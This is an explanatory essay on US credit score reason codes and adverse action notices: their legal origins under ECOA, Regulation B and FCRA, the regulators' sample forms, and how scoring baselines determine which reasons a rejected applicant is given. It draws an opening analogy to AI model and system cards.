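# What decades of credit score reason codes reveal about standardized AI disclosure

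## What is a reason code, and what is a rejected borrower told?

A reason code is a short code that a lender receives with a credit score, and it stands for one factor that lowered the score. Each code has a matching reason statement, which the applicant reads. Code 08, for instance, stands for "Too many inquiries last 12 months". United States law has required lenders since the 1970s to tell people why they turned them down, and reason codes let lenders do this automatically. The reason statements appear in a letter called an adverse action notice. "Adverse action" is the legal term for refusing credit, canceling an account, changing its terms for the worse, or offering much less than the applicant asked for.

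Developers of artificial intelligence now publish standard documents too. A model card is a structured document that describes a model's intended uses, test results and limits. A system card is a longer report, issued with a major AI release, on the system's abilities, risks, tests and safeguards. These cards are only loosely comparable to a credit notice, because a notice explains one decision to one person and a card describes how a model behaves in general. But in both cases an organisation describes a model, in a more or less fixed format and mostly in its own words, to people who cannot look inside it. Lenders have been doing this for about fifty years, long enough to see patterns in how the format is used.

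### From credit file to letter

Suppose Dana Reyes applies online for a credit card. The lender (the "creditor" in the statutes) is the bank that issues the card and decides whether to approve her. A credit bureau (a "consumer reporting agency" in the statutes) keeps the file on her past borrowing; the three largest are Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. A score vendor, such as FICO, built the formula that turns the file into a number. The main regulator is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency that writes the detailed rules, although other agencies supervise some kinds of lender.

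The bank's software asks Experian for Dana's file and a score. Experian runs the vendor's model over the file and sends back a number. In its simplest form the model is a scorecard, which gives points for each factor in an application or credit file and adds them up:

score = p₁(x₁) + p₂(x₂) + … + pₙ(xₙ)

Here x₁ is the applicant's value on the first factor, say the age of her oldest account, and p₁ is the rule that converts that value into points. The toy scorecard below has five factors and a maximum of 300 points. The points and Dana's file are invented, but the codes and sentences come from FICO's (2025) list for lenders that buy its scores through Experian. The first of those sentences is shortened.

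| Factor | Dana's file | Points | Code | Reason statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of card limits in use | 91% | 15 of 90 | 10 | Ratio of balance to limit on … rev accts too high |
| Payment record | One late payment, eight months ago | 45 of 100 | 13 | Time since delinquency is too recent or unknown |
| Age of oldest account | Three years | 30 of 60 | 14 | Length of time accounts have been established |
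| Applications for credit in the past year | Six | 10 of 30 | 08 | Too many inquiries last 12 months |
| Mix of credit | Cards and a car loan | 20 of 20 | none | none |

Dana's total is 120. The bank's cut-off is, say, 170, so its software declines the application. Along with the 120 come four codes, one for each factor on which she fell short, the largest shortfall first. (The toy measures shortfall from the maximum; real systems often use a different baseline, meaning the person or group with whom they compare the applicant.)

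The bank's software then looks up each code in a table and prints the matching sentence. This step is easy to get wrong because the same code can mean different things at different credit bureaus. In the FICO table, code 19 means that too few accounts are currently paid as agreed at Equifax and Experian, but at TransUnion it means that the last inquiry is too recent. An inquiry is the record left in a borrower's file when a lender asks to see it. FICO also advises lenders to have their legal and compliance staff review the sentences and change them as needed. If the bank leaves them unchanged, Dana's letter will refer to her "rev accts", short for revolving accounts, such as credit cards, which let people borrow repeatedly as they repay.

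Under Regulation B, the CFPB's rules on credit discrimination, the bank has 30 days from the completed application to notify her. The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* requires a written notice with the action taken, the lender's name and address, a paragraph on the law against credit discrimination, the name of the federal agency that oversees the lender, and the reasons for the decision. A lender can write its own letter or adapt one of the regulator's sample forms. Afterwards it must generally keep its records of a consumer's application for 25 months, according to the Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, a guide for bank compliance staff.

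### Two laws, two lists

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B require a lender to state in the letter the specific, principal reasons for its decision. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to disclose that, along with any credit score it used and the key factors that lowered the score.

The first statute covers the lender's decision. The U.S. Code's *§ 1691. Scope of prohibition* entitles every applicant who suffers adverse action to a statement of the specific reasons for it. Under Regulation B, a lender may not simply cite its "internal standards or policies" or tell the applicant only that she failed to reach a qualifying score. Dana's bank therefore cannot just tell her that she got 120 and needed 170. It needs the factors behind her score, which is why reason codes are so useful to a lender that decides by score.

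The second statute is meant to let people find out that something in their credit file hurt them and correct it if it is wrong. Section 1681m of the U.S. Code requires the lender to name the bureau, tell the applicant that she can get a free copy of her report and dispute its contents, and disclose the score. The lender must also give the score's date, the range of possible scores, the name of whoever supplied it, and the key factors. The U.S. Code's *§ 1681g. Disclosures to consumers* defines key factors as the elements that lowered the person's score, in order of their effect. It caps the list at four, except that the lender must include the number of inquiries if it is a key factor, even when four others rank above it, so applicants occasionally get a fifth code. Some people get fewer than four, which FICO says happens in cases such as high-scoring files.

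Regulation B sets no such cap on the number of reasons for a decision. The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, advises only that listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

Regulation B changed in 2026, but lenders' duty to give reasons did not. The law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three amendments that took effect on July 21. The CFPB removed liability for lending policies that have discriminatory effects without discriminatory intent, narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying, and restricted special-purpose credit programs, which lenders set up for disadvantaged groups. Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) reports that the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers sued over those three changes on October 29.

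In Dana's case, the reasons for the decision and the factors behind the score are the same four items because the score alone decided the outcome. If she had instead scored 210, comfortably above the cut-off, but earned too little for the credit limit she wanted, the bank would have refused her on income. The commentary requires the stated reasons to come from the part of the process that the applicant failed, so the bank would have to give her income as the principal reason and could not list anything from her credit file.

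The notice still lists the key factors. The Federal Reserve Board, which ran Regulation B before the CFPB did, explained why in the Federal Register (2011), when it added credit scores to the sample forms. A lender has "used" a score unless the score played no role in the refusal, and it must list the top four factors whether or not their effect was substantial. So if the bank gave Dana's score any weight, she is refused for her income but also reads up to four criticisms of a credit file that had passed. The two lists have different headings, but a reader who misses the distinction might pay down a card and apply again, only to be refused because her income hasn't changed.

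Some lenders asked the Board to let them print only one of the two lists, and others wanted to replace the second list with a cross-reference where the items were identical. The Board refused. It acknowledged that a key factor may also be a reason for the decision, but noted that income, employment and residence can lead to a denial without affecting the score. It also judged that separate lists would be clearer for consumers. Under the current commentary, disclosing the key factors does not satisfy the duty to give reasons. Ammermann (2013), an examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, adds in *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* that a lender may not give a general reference to those factors as its reason either. Ammermann also wrote that violations over the content of notices often involved inaccurate, ambiguous or confusing statements of the principal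 reasons.

The lists can also arrive at different times. Regulation B lets a lender leave the reasons for denial out of the first letter and instead tell the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them. That letter must still include the score and its key factors, so an applicant who never asks learns what lowered her score but not why the lender rejected her.

An applicant can also receive reasons without a score. Many lenders build their own scorecards, which mix bureau data with answers from the application form. According to the Federal Register notice, the resulting number falls outside the statutory definition of a credit score, so the lender need not reveal it. If the lender based its refusal on that number, though, it must still tell the applicant why she scored badly compared with others.

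So no single party can explain the whole result to the applicant. The lender made the decision, but it may have bought the score. In 2011 a commenter asked the Board whether a lender could pass on the bureau's key factors without verifying them. The Board answered that the lender could rely on them and that the bureau is in the best position to identify them. The bureau holds the file, but every notice that draws on a credit report must state that the bureau did not make the decision and cannot give the specific reasons for it. If the bureau merely distributes another company's score, it need not explain the score further, but it must supply the name, address and website of the vendor, which knows the model but has never dealt with Dana.

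### Standard wording and boilerplate

Every sentence in Dana's letter is a stock sentence, but that alone does not make the letter boilerplate, which here means text that reads the same whatever the facts of the case. Many people receive the words "Too many inquiries last 12 months". If the system works, they are all people whose recent inquiries lowered their scores, so finding those words in a letter still tells us something about the person who received it.

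Some of the letter is deliberately boilerplate, and this is harmless. The paragraph on credit discrimination, for example, must closely follow the regulation's text, so it has no reason to vary between applicants. Boilerplate becomes a problem when it replaces text that should vary.

The Board's draft forms for the 2011 rule included a sentence in which the lender states that it obtained the applicant's credit score and used it in the decision. Some lenders asked to write "may have used" in all cases, because when a loan officer weighs a joint application by judgment, it may be unclear afterwards whether one applicant's score counted. That wording would have been true of every applicant, so any lender could have used it safely. The Board rejected it because every consumer would have been told only that the score "may" have been used, which would probably have confused them and made the disclosure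 much less valuable. It preferred to let lenders write "used" even where there was some doubt.

One letter is rarely enough to expose boilerplate. If a bank printed "Length of time accounts have been established" on every refusal, each letter would look as specific as Dana's, and some would be correct. Only someone who could compare many letters with the files behind them would notice that the bank gave the same reason regardless of the facts, and an applicant sees only their own letter and file.

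A statement can also depend on the facts and still tell its reader very little. Code 13 in Dana's letter covers both a late payment that is too recent and one whose date is unknown, and she has to work out which applies to her. Under the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002*, which contains the sample forms, a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. FICO's table has several statements like this. An applicant who reads "Number of established accounts", for example, cannot tell whether she has too many or too few.

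## Why must lenders give reasons, and where did the standard form come from?

The duty to give reasons grew out of a law against sex discrimination. President Ford signed the first Equal Credit Opportunity Act in October 1974. When it took effect on October 28, 1975, it covered discrimination only by sex and marital status, and it did not require lenders to explain a refusal. Congress had told the Federal Reserve Board to write the rules for the Act, and the Board almost left out a requirement to give reasons before adding one to Regulation B on its own initiative.

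The Board's first draft gives some idea of what women faced when they applied for credit. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *Proposed New Regulation B Implementing the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* (1975), a circular that forwarded the draft to banks that April, lists the practices the Board meant to ban. These included giving applicants points for being married, ignoring part of a person's income because of their sex or marital status, and asking about birth control. The draft also entitled rejected applicants to a "clear and meaningful" written statement of the reasons if they asked for one.

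By September the Board had dropped the requirement to give reasons. Its second draft, described in the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *Regulation B* (1975), required lenders only to tell applicants their decision. The final regulation restored the requirement, again only for applicants who asked. In *Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, a review of the law's first few years, Rohner (1979) considers the right to reasons probably the most hotly contested part of both the original regulation and the amendments that followed.

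Those amendments became law on March 23, 1976 and took effect a year later. They extended the Act to race, colour, religion, national origin, age, income from public assistance, and the good-faith use of rights under the consumer credit laws. They also wrote the right to specific reasons into the statute and expanded that right to cover, for example, a lender worsening the terms of one customer's account, whereas the 1975 regulation had required an explanation only when a lender refused or ended credit.

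### What the reasons were for

The Senate committee that reported on the 1976 bill gave three purposes for the requirement. One was to deter discrimination, since lenders who know they must explain their decisions have more reason to avoid illegal ones. Another was to teach rejected applicants where they fell short. The committee's examples were a short time living in the area, a recent change of job and too much debt. The last was to let applicants correct mistakes when a lender had acted on wrong or incomplete information. These purposes call for different kinds of explanation.

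Requiring reasons can deter discrimination only if the lender must state its real reason, even one the applicant can do nothing about. But a true reason can still conceal discrimination. Rohner describes a settlement in which Alden's, a Chicago mail-order house, agreed to stop automatically rejecting waitresses, a policy it did not apply to waiters. (Alden's did not admit to breaking the law.) If Alden's had sent a rejected waitress a letter giving "Type of occupation" as the reason, a phrase from one of the CFPB's current sample letters, the letter would have been accurate. But she would have had to know how Alden's treated waiters to recognize the discrimination.

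Often only a large set of applications can show whether a lending criterion is biased. Rohner also mentions a suit against a card issuer, Central Charge Service, over its use of length of employment, which the plaintiff said worked against women. The plaintiff dropped the case after an analysis of the company's applications found no statistically significant bias. A letter giving one applicant "Length of employment" as the reason would not have helped either side.

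An explanation meant to teach should focus on what the applicant can change and say roughly how much she needs to change it. Someone who has just moved can do little about a short time at her address except wait, so a helpful adviser might skip it and talk about her card balances. But lenders can't be allowed to choose reasons this way, because they could also leave out the ones that most embarrass them.

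Correcting a mistake takes more detail than either of the other purposes. Dana Reyes, whose card application the bank declined, lost points for a payment that was late eight months ago. If the account isn't hers, a sentence about a recent delinquency tells her what sort of entry to look for, but to dispute it she needs to know which lender reported the payment and when. She would also want to know about every error that cost her points, including small ones that a short list of main reasons leaves out. But a letter with all of those entries would make it harder to see what mattered most.

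The requirement to give specific, principal reasons mostly serves the first two purposes. The applicant has to get most of the detail she needs to correct a mistake by requesting her file from the credit bureau under the Fair Credit Reporting Act.

The Board sometimes treated reasons only as a service to the applicant. In May 1976 it excused lenders from explaining why they had refused business loans of more than $100,000. Businesses that wanted smaller loans could still get reasons if they asked in writing. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *Equal Credit Opportunity* (1976), the Board thought that in large commercial deals the cost to the lender outweighed the benefit to the applicant. This comparison leaves out deterrence, which mostly benefits people other than the applicant who receives the reasons.

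### A form that lenders could safely copy

In July 1976 the Board proposed a new Regulation B to carry out the amendments. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *Proposed Revision of Regulation B Implementing the 1976 Amendments* (1976) reprints the text. Under the proposal, a statement of reasons was sufficient if it was specific and gave the primary reason or reasons. Lenders could not cite only their internal standards or a failing score, a ban that still applies today. The draft did not explain how a lender that used scores should pick its reasons. A later proceeding, which ran from 1979 to 1983, took up that question.

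Lenders could write their own statement, as a checklist or a letter, or use the sample that the Board supplied. The sample came with a safe harbour, meaning that a lender that completed it properly was treated as having complied with the law. A lender that used its own form had to make sure that it met the statute, and bore the risk if it didn't.

Under the original Act, an applicant could sue for actual losses and up to $10,000 in punitive damages. In a class action, the limit on punitive damages was the lesser of $100,000 and 1 percent of the lender's net worth. Lenders could not get their own forms approved either, because the Board let some of its officials issue interpretations of the regulation but expressly gave them no authority to approve a particular lender's forms. Copying the published sample was therefore the surest way for a lender to know in advance that its form was acceptable.

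Small lenders had the most to gain from a standard form. The Act covered department stores and finance companies as well as banks, and many of them had no legal department. The Board offered sample application forms because, it noted, many lenders, particularly small ones, had found it difficult to design their own under the 1975 rules, and lenders had spent substantial sums on getting proper ones. It did not repeat this argument for the statement of reasons, but the problem was much the same. Legal advice on a form costs about as much for a lender with two hundred applications a year as for one with two hundred thousand. Congress also let the smallest lenders, those that had received 150 or fewer applications in the previous year, give the notices orally.

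Standard wording suited large lenders too. In early 1976, several companies told the Board that they used computer-generated form letters to announce decisions and explain refusals. They were worried about a proposal to make them keep a copy of every notice. The Board replied that they could instead note in the applicant's file which form letter they had sent. Such a note is an adequate record only if the letter's wording is fixed. So even before the statutory right took effect, some lenders had a system much like the one Dana's bank uses, in which a brief computer entry stands for a sentence in a letter.

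A lawsuit soon showed the risk of lenders writing their own explanations. Exxon had turned down a credit application from an unmarried woman, Ms. Carroll, without giving a reason. When she wrote to ask why, Exxon sent a form letter saying that the credit bureau had not responded "adversely" but could provide little or no definitive information about her established credit. In *Carroll v. Exxon* (1977), a federal court found this explanation unsatisfactory.

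As Rohner points out, Exxon presumably meant that the bureau had no credit history for her. By 1978 a lender could say this by ticking "no credit file" or "insufficient credit file" on the Board's sample form. Those phrases are clearer than Exxon's sentence, but not much more informative. A lender that ticked one of them truthfully could have relied on the regulation in its defense. Rohner thought the case might be a sign that courts would impose their own ideas of an adequate reason, whatever the Board had approved. Even so, a lender reading about *Carroll* would have had good reason to stay close to the Board's wording.

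### What is on the checklist

The form is slightly older than the statutory right to reasons, so the Board chose the list of reasons before Congress had finished setting out their purpose. According to the Board, the list in its July 1976 proposal was identical to the one in the 1975 regulation except for its title. The table, which slightly simplifies the wording, compares that list with the checklist in the CFPB's current Form C-1. A credit reference is a lender or shop where the applicant already has an account.

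| Subject | July 1976 proposal | Current Form C-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Application and references | 3: application not completed; lack of references; reference too new to check | 4: application incomplete; too few references; unacceptable type; could not verify them |
| Employment | 4: unemployed; temporary or irregular work; could not verify; length of employment | 3: temporary or irregular work; could not verify; length of employment |
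| Income and debts | 3: income insufficient; could not confirm; applicant refused information | 3: income too low for the amount requested; debts too high for income; could not verify income |
| Residence | 2: too short a period; temporary | 3: length; temporary; could not verify |
| Credit record | None, only a line naming the credit bureau | 9: no file; limited experience; poor record with this lender; delinquency with others; collection or judgment; garnishment or attachment; foreclosure or repossession; bankruptcy; number of recent inquiries |
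| Collateral | None | 1: value or type not sufficient |
| Terms requested | 1: lender does not customarily offer them to anyone | None |
| **Total, apart from "other"** | **13** | **23** |

Most of the added reasons concern the applicant's credit record. The 1976 draft had space for the name, address and telephone number of a credit bureau that had supplied information, but no box for what the bureau had reported. An applicant with a recent bankruptcy and an applicant with no file at all could have received the same form with the same line ticked, unless the lender wrote something under "other". By 1978 the Board had begun to fix this by adding the two lines about missing or thin credit files that Rohner mentions.

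When the Board rewrote Regulation B in 1985, it expanded the single form into a set of sample notices in an appendix, with complete letters as well as a checklist. The CFPB took over the regulation in July 2011, and the appendix now contains ten forms. Lenders can use five of them to give reasons for adverse action. Form C-1 is the checklist, and Form C-2 puts a shorter list into the body of a letter. Form C-3 is a letter for lenders that use credit scoring, with four reasons filled in as examples. Form C-4 is for lenders that refuse the original request but offer different terms, and it leaves the reasons blank. Form C-7 is a short letter for business credit, with a few examples of reasons the lender might insert.

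The longer checklist is more specific overall, but its residence item is less informative. The 1976 form had "too short a period" under residence, while the current form has only "Length of residence". Dropping "unemployed" was less of a loss. The Board had to attach a footnote to that item explaining that it did not cover retired people and was not a sufficient reason for refusing someone with income from public assistance. Without the footnote, a lender could have used an approved phrase to turn away two of the groups that the 1976 amendments had just protected.

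Some of the 23 reasons work well for helping applicants correct problems. An applicant who reads that the lender could not verify her income, employment, address or references knows to send better evidence, and one whose application was incomplete knows to complete it. When the reason is something like a limited credit history, she mostly has to wait. A lender that refused someone because of her race could easily tick another reason on the list, so the form can deter discrimination only if somebody compares the ticked reasons with the files.

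The checklist fits three of Dana's four shortfalls fairly well. The bank could tick the items for delinquency with other lenders, limited credit experience and recent inquiries. No item matches her largest shortfall, which is that she has used 91 percent of her card limits. "Excessive obligations in relation to income" sounds similar, but her score compares her balances with her limits, not with her income.

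The bank would have to add a reason or use the "other" line, because ticking the nearest item does not satisfy the law. The CFPB describes its forms as illustrative and expects lenders to change the list if it lacks reasons they commonly use, suggesting "inadequate down payment" as one possible addition. The safe harbour covers only proper use of a form, so it does not protect a lender that ticks an untrue reason. But because of the safe harbour, nobody is likely to challenge a printed reason as too vague. A reason the bank writes itself might be more accurate, but someone at the bank has to draft it and defend its wording.

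### The option of waiting to be asked

A lender's right to withhold its reasons until the applicant asks also dates from these years. The 1975 regulation required lenders to give reasons only on request, and the 1976 amendments kept this as an option. Under the Board's July proposal, a lender that chose this option had 30 days to answer a request, and its first letter had to include the name, address and telephone number of a person or office that could supply the reasons. The lender could give the reasons only orally if it told the applicant that she could have them confirmed in writing.

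The CFPB's sample for this purpose, Form C-5, is also a safe harbour. In it, the lender thanks the applicant, says it has reviewed her request carefully and regrets that it cannot approve it, and tells her whom to contact for the reasons. Apart from any details about a credit report or score, the letter is boilerplate.

This weakens deterrence less than it weakens the other two purposes. The lender doesn't know who will ask, so it needs a reason it can defend for everyone it turns down. But an applicant who takes the letter as final and never replies won't learn that the bank refused her because it couldn't verify her employment, even if one phone call to her employer would have settled the matter.

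## How does a scoring system pick its reasons?

A lender can tell from a scorecard total whether an applicant passed, but not why an applicant failed. Every factor on which the applicant earned less than the maximum lowered the total, so the lender needs another rule to decide which of those factors were the principal reasons.

Take another invented applicant, Luis Ortega. His lender uses a scorecard with four factors and approves anyone who gets at least 200 points.

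| Factor | Luis's points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation (share of card limits in use) | 30 | 75 |
| Length of credit history | 25 | 60 |
| Inquiries | 20 | 30 |
| Payment record | 90 | 100 |
| **Total** | **165** | **265** |

Luis is 35 points short of the pass mark and 100 points short of a perfect total. One way to find the reason is to ask which factor would have got him approved if he had earned full points on it. Full points for utilisation would have taken him to 210, and full points for length of history would have taken him to exactly 200, so both qualify. This test doesn't rank the two, and it may find no factor for a weaker applicant. Someone who lost 50 points on utilisation, 40 on length of history, 15 on inquiries and 40 on payment record would have a total of 120. No single factor could supply the 80 points she needs, but the lender must still give her a reason.

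A loan officer who decides by judgment can explain her decision more easily, at least in principle, because she can report what put her off. The Federal Reserve's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2003) treats the two kinds of lender separately. It defines a credit scoring system as one that evaluates applicants "mechanically, based on key attributes". To qualify as statistically sound, the system must be based on data about good and bad past applicants, and the lender must re-test it periodically. Any other method counts as judgmental, including an unvalidated, home-made points table.

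A scorecard helps with one part of the problem. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that a model's features are rarely directly comparable because they are on unrelated numerical scales. A scorecard converts months and percentages into points, so the lender can compare them. The lender still needs a baseline to measure how far Luis fell short.

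### Four years of argument

In April 1979 the Federal Reserve Board asked the public how Regulation B should apply to several credit-scoring practices, according to the Federal Reserve's *Annual Report to the Congress on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* (1980). One question was how lenders should select and disclose their reasons for refusing credit. The other two concerned income. Some lenders gave points for the number of jobs or sources of income an applicant had, and some gave none for the amount that came from part-time work, a pension or alimony. Because many people asked for more time, the Board moved the deadline from June to August, and in July its staff published a paper to help the discussion. The Board received about 300 comments.

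In 1979, the Federal Trade Commission, which policed retailers and finance companies, obtained settlements requiring a large retailer and a large sales finance company to give specific principal reasons for their credit decisions. But lenders that used scores to make those decisions still had no guidance on which reasons to name.

Creditors wanted freedom to choose the method for picking reasons, but consumer advocates feared that lenders would use it to hide discrimination. Suppose a lender suspected that its points for length of credit history worked against married women, whose accounts had often been in their husbands' names. If free to use any method, it could look for one that listed utilisation first and length of history last, or left length of history out. Every reason in the letter would still be true. Capon (1978) had already warned in *Discrimination in Screening of Credit Applicants*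 that point scoring may be objective and still let lenders discriminate arbitrarily against individuals.

The lenders' position was reasonable too, given that a sum of points has no obviously correct main reason. The Board's Consumer Advisory Council, whose members represented consumers, creditors and universities, sided with them. It voted 11–0 to let lenders that used scores give either reasons from the arithmetic of the score or judgmental reasons, meaning the kind a loan officer might give after reading the file. (It could not agree on whether such lenders could take their reasons from the Board's sample form when the score used different factors.)

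The vote would have given lenders a lot of freedom in choosing which reasons to give. An employee reviewing Luis's file after the computer refused him might have cited a late payment, since loan officers dislike them. Luis would probably have believed it. But he earned 90 of the 100 points for his payment record, so the letter would have misled him about why he failed.

Legal scholars studied the problem while the Board was still considering it. Taylor (1980), in *Meeting the Equal Credit Opportunity Act's Specificity Requirement*, examined how the duty to be specific applied to judgmental and statistical scoring systems.

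In August 1980 the Federal Reserve Board proposed two interpretations of Regulation B, one on the consideration of income and the other on the disclosure of reasons (Federal Reserve, *Extension of comment period on two proposed interpretations of Regulation B*, 1980). The Board extended the comment period again that October and received about 300 more comments. It issued a revision in 1982, and the interpretation took effect on April 1, 1983.

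Against the council's unanimous advice, the Board decided that the rules on reasons "apply equally to both judgmental and credit scoring systems", and that a lender's reasons must relate to factors it actually scored or considered. A federal appeals court quoted the new text in *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation* (708 F.2d 143). If a lender refuses Luis on his score alone, it can't give as its reason something an employee notices in the file afterwards, because that played no part in the decision.

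The current commentary on Regulation B likewise requires that when a lender decides by score, its reasons "relate only to those factors actually scored". *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, a 2026 paper on how to judge explanations of models, quotes this wording and treats it as unaffected by the 2026 amendments. The commentary also requires lenders to disclose the actual reason, such as "age of automobile", even if the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness. Regulators have therefore put faithfulness, or how closely an explanation matches what the model did, ahead of whether the explanation makes sense to the reader.

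### Two approved baselines and one common one

Luis's lender has four scored factors to choose from and must rank them. The Board's staff suggested two ways of doing so in the official commentary, which first appeared in 1985. Both compare the applicant's points with other people's. Write sᵢ for the applicant's points on factor i and bᵢ for the baseline on that factor. The shortfall is then

dᵢ = bᵢ − sᵢ

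and the factors with the largest shortfalls become the reasons. The methods differ only in whose points make up the baseline. If T is the pass mark and ε is a small margin, they are:

- **Near-pass baseline:** bᵢ = average of sᵢ over applicants whose total is between T and T + ε
- **All-applicant baseline:** bᵢ = average of sᵢ over all applicants

The commentary describes the near-pass group as applicants "at or slightly above" the minimum passing score, but doesn't give a number for "slightly". A lender can calculate the averages while building the system or once it is in use. It can also use any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either approved method.

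Many lenders and bureaus instead use the maximum as the baseline, so bᵢ is the most points that factor i can give. *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability* (McBurnett, Turner and colleagues, 2021), a paper by Equifax staff, calls this method, "points below maximum", an industry standard. It describes the calculation for logistic regression, a common statistical model that multiplies each factor by a weight and adds up the results. For each factor, the modeller subtracts the applicant's value from the best possible value and multiplies the difference by the weight, then ranks the answers. The codes for Dana's score in the earlier example followed the same principle.

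The table applies all three baselines to Luis. A negative shortfall means that he did better than the baseline.

| Factor | Luis | Near-pass average | Shortfall | All-applicant average | Shortfall | Maximum | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 30 | 45 | 15 | 55 | **25** | 75 | **45** |
| Length of history | 25 | 50 | **25** | 40 | 15 | 60 | 35 |
| Inquiries | 20 | 22 | 2 | 25 | 5 | 30 | 10 |
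| Payment record | 90 | 85 | −5 | 75 | −15 | 100 | 10 |
| **Total** | **165** | **202** | **37** | **195** | **30** | **265** | **100** |

The main reason for refusing Luis is his short credit history under the near-pass baseline, and his utilisation under the other two. His file, the scorecard and the decision are the same in all three cases.

The difference could change what Luis does next. He may conclude that he can only wait if the letter lists length of history first, but start paying down his cards if it lists utilisation first. Either letter would comply with the regulation, and he has no way of knowing that he could have received the other.

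Luis could not learn from either letter how to pass. Barocas and colleagues note that the approved methods do not measure an applicant's distance from the decision boundary, which for Luis is the pass mark. He needs 35 more points. Bringing his length of history up to the near-pass average would add 25 and take him to 190, and so would bringing his utilisation up to the all-applicant average. He could therefore fix the first reason in either letter, to the standard the lender had used to pick it, and the lender would still refuse him. He would have to deal with both factors, which would take him to 205.

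### Why the baselines disagree

People who only just pass all have totals close to 200, so anyone among them who is weak on one factor must be strong on another. In the example, they have longer histories and better payment records than applicants in general but score worse on utilisation. Luis's heavy card use is therefore fairly normal among them, and his short history stands out, but among all applicants his card use stands out more.

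Barocas and colleagues loosely describe this group as the population that receives credit. The commentary includes only applicants who barely pass, and the difference can change which reasons a lender gives. Many approved applicants have excellent files, so averaging over all of them would set a standard closer to the maximum. Luis's shortfall would then look larger on weaknesses that barely approved applicants usually share.

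Even within the near-pass group, the lender's answer can depend on whom it includes. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, another 2026 paper, describes an applicant who had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53 percent of the available revolving credit. The delinquency was the largest problem when the researchers compared the applicant with a broad sample of people who had nearly failed. They then compared the applicant with passing applicants whose delinquency histories were more similar. Those people used 27 percent of their available revolving credit on average, and the applicant's revolving credit use became the largest problem.

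That second answer may be more useful, since people can pay down a card but can't undo a missed payment. But comparing an applicant with people who share her worst feature will tend to make that feature look unimportant. If they were like her in every respect, the lender would find no reasons at all.

Each baseline also depends on a different factor outside the applicant's file. The near-pass baseline depends on the pass mark. If Luis's lender raised the mark to 220, it would have to compare him with a new group, and his main reason might change. The all-applicant baseline depends on who applies. Suppose the lender advertised to people with heavy card debts, and the average for utilisation fell from 55 points to 44 while the other averages stayed the same. Luis's shortfall on utilisation would drop from 25 to 14, and length of history, at 15, would become his main reason even though his file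 hadn't changed.

Because the maximum depends only on the scorecard, a bureau can calculate points below maximum without knowing a lender's pass mark or anything about the lender's other applicants. This makes the method convenient for a score that many lenders buy.

The all-applicant baseline can also fail to produce any reason for a refusal. Under any of these methods, an applicant's shortfalls add up to the difference between the baseline total and her own. People in the near-pass group have all passed, so their average total is always higher than that of someone who failed, and she must fall short of their average on at least one factor. She may not fall short of the all-applicant average on any factor. In the example, applicants average 195 points, which is below the pass mark. Someone with 56 points for utilisation, 41 for length of history, 25 for inquiries and 76 for payment record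 would total 198. The lender would refuse her even though she matched or beat the average on every factor. The law requires a reason for that refusal, but an approved method would produce none, so the lender would have to find its reasons another way.

Using the maximum has the opposite problem, because nearly everyone falls short of it and gets reason codes. VantageScore's *Did You Know*, a page for consumers, explains that a person with a score of 825 out of 850 will still get codes for the missing 25 points. She might read that she has too many inquiries, even though almost any lender would welcome her score. VantageScore says the codes are meant to explain why a score isn't higher, not why it is low. A critic in the Boston Fed's *Perspectives on Credit Scoring and Fair Mortgage Lending* complained that everyone gets four generic codes whether their scores are good or bad. That is a slight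 exaggeration, since some high scorers get fewer, but the method does encourage the practice.

As a result, the letter to a failed applicant like Luis can include criticisms that are true but unimportant. His payment record is better than that of the average applicant and the average person who just passed, so neither approved method would count it against him. Under the points-below-maximum method, it ties with inquiries, each 10 points short of the maximum. A lender that filled all four places would list it, and Luis might spend his effort on the one part of his file that was already good. A factor on which hardly anyone earns full points would also appear in many letters, including those to people who did well on it by any ordinary standard.

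It is hard to say whether points below maximum is "substantially similar" to an approved method. For Luis, it puts the first two reasons in the same order as the all-applicant baseline does, but the near-pass baseline reverses them. The requirement is fairly loose, because a lender has to match only one of the approved methods and those methods can give different results. Barocas and colleagues add that it isn't clear whether firms use the methods in the commentary at all. If the Equifax staff are right about the industry standard, many rejected applicants get reasons from a method that the regulators never described.

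Creditors therefore got much of the latitude they asked for in 1979. They can't invent a judgmental reason for a decision based on a score, but they can choose among several ways of ranking the scored factors. The consumer advocates' worry still partly applies, because a lender could try each baseline on its past applications and adopt the one that produced the least embarrassing letters. Choosing a baseline for each applicant would be harder, because the lender would have trouble explaining why it kept switching methods.

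### How many reasons to give

Once the lender has ranked the factors, it must decide how many to list. Under the commentary, it must include every factor that was a principal reason for the refusal. The commentary's advice to stop at four conflicts with this requirement only if an applicant had five or more principal reasons. In that case the lender should list them all, because the limit of four is only advice.

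Barocas and colleagues observe that in practice lenders give only four reasons. One likely explanation is that the Fair Credit Reporting Act caps its separate list of key factors at four. A lender that already receives four codes with a score has little reason to work out a fifth for the other list.

Neither the statute nor the regulation precisely defines "principal", which weakens the ban on omissions. A lender can treat the four largest shortfalls as the principal reasons and everything below them as minor, and so comply with the ban whatever the fifth factor was.

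This would do Luis no harm. With the near-pass baseline, he falls short by a combined 42 points on three factors, and length of history and utilisation account for 40 of them. A letter with those two reasons would be close to a full explanation. Adding inquiries would be accurate, since he did fall 2 points short there, but he might put off applying for credit for a year and gain almost nothing. In a case like his, a lender that always lists four reasons makes the letter worse.

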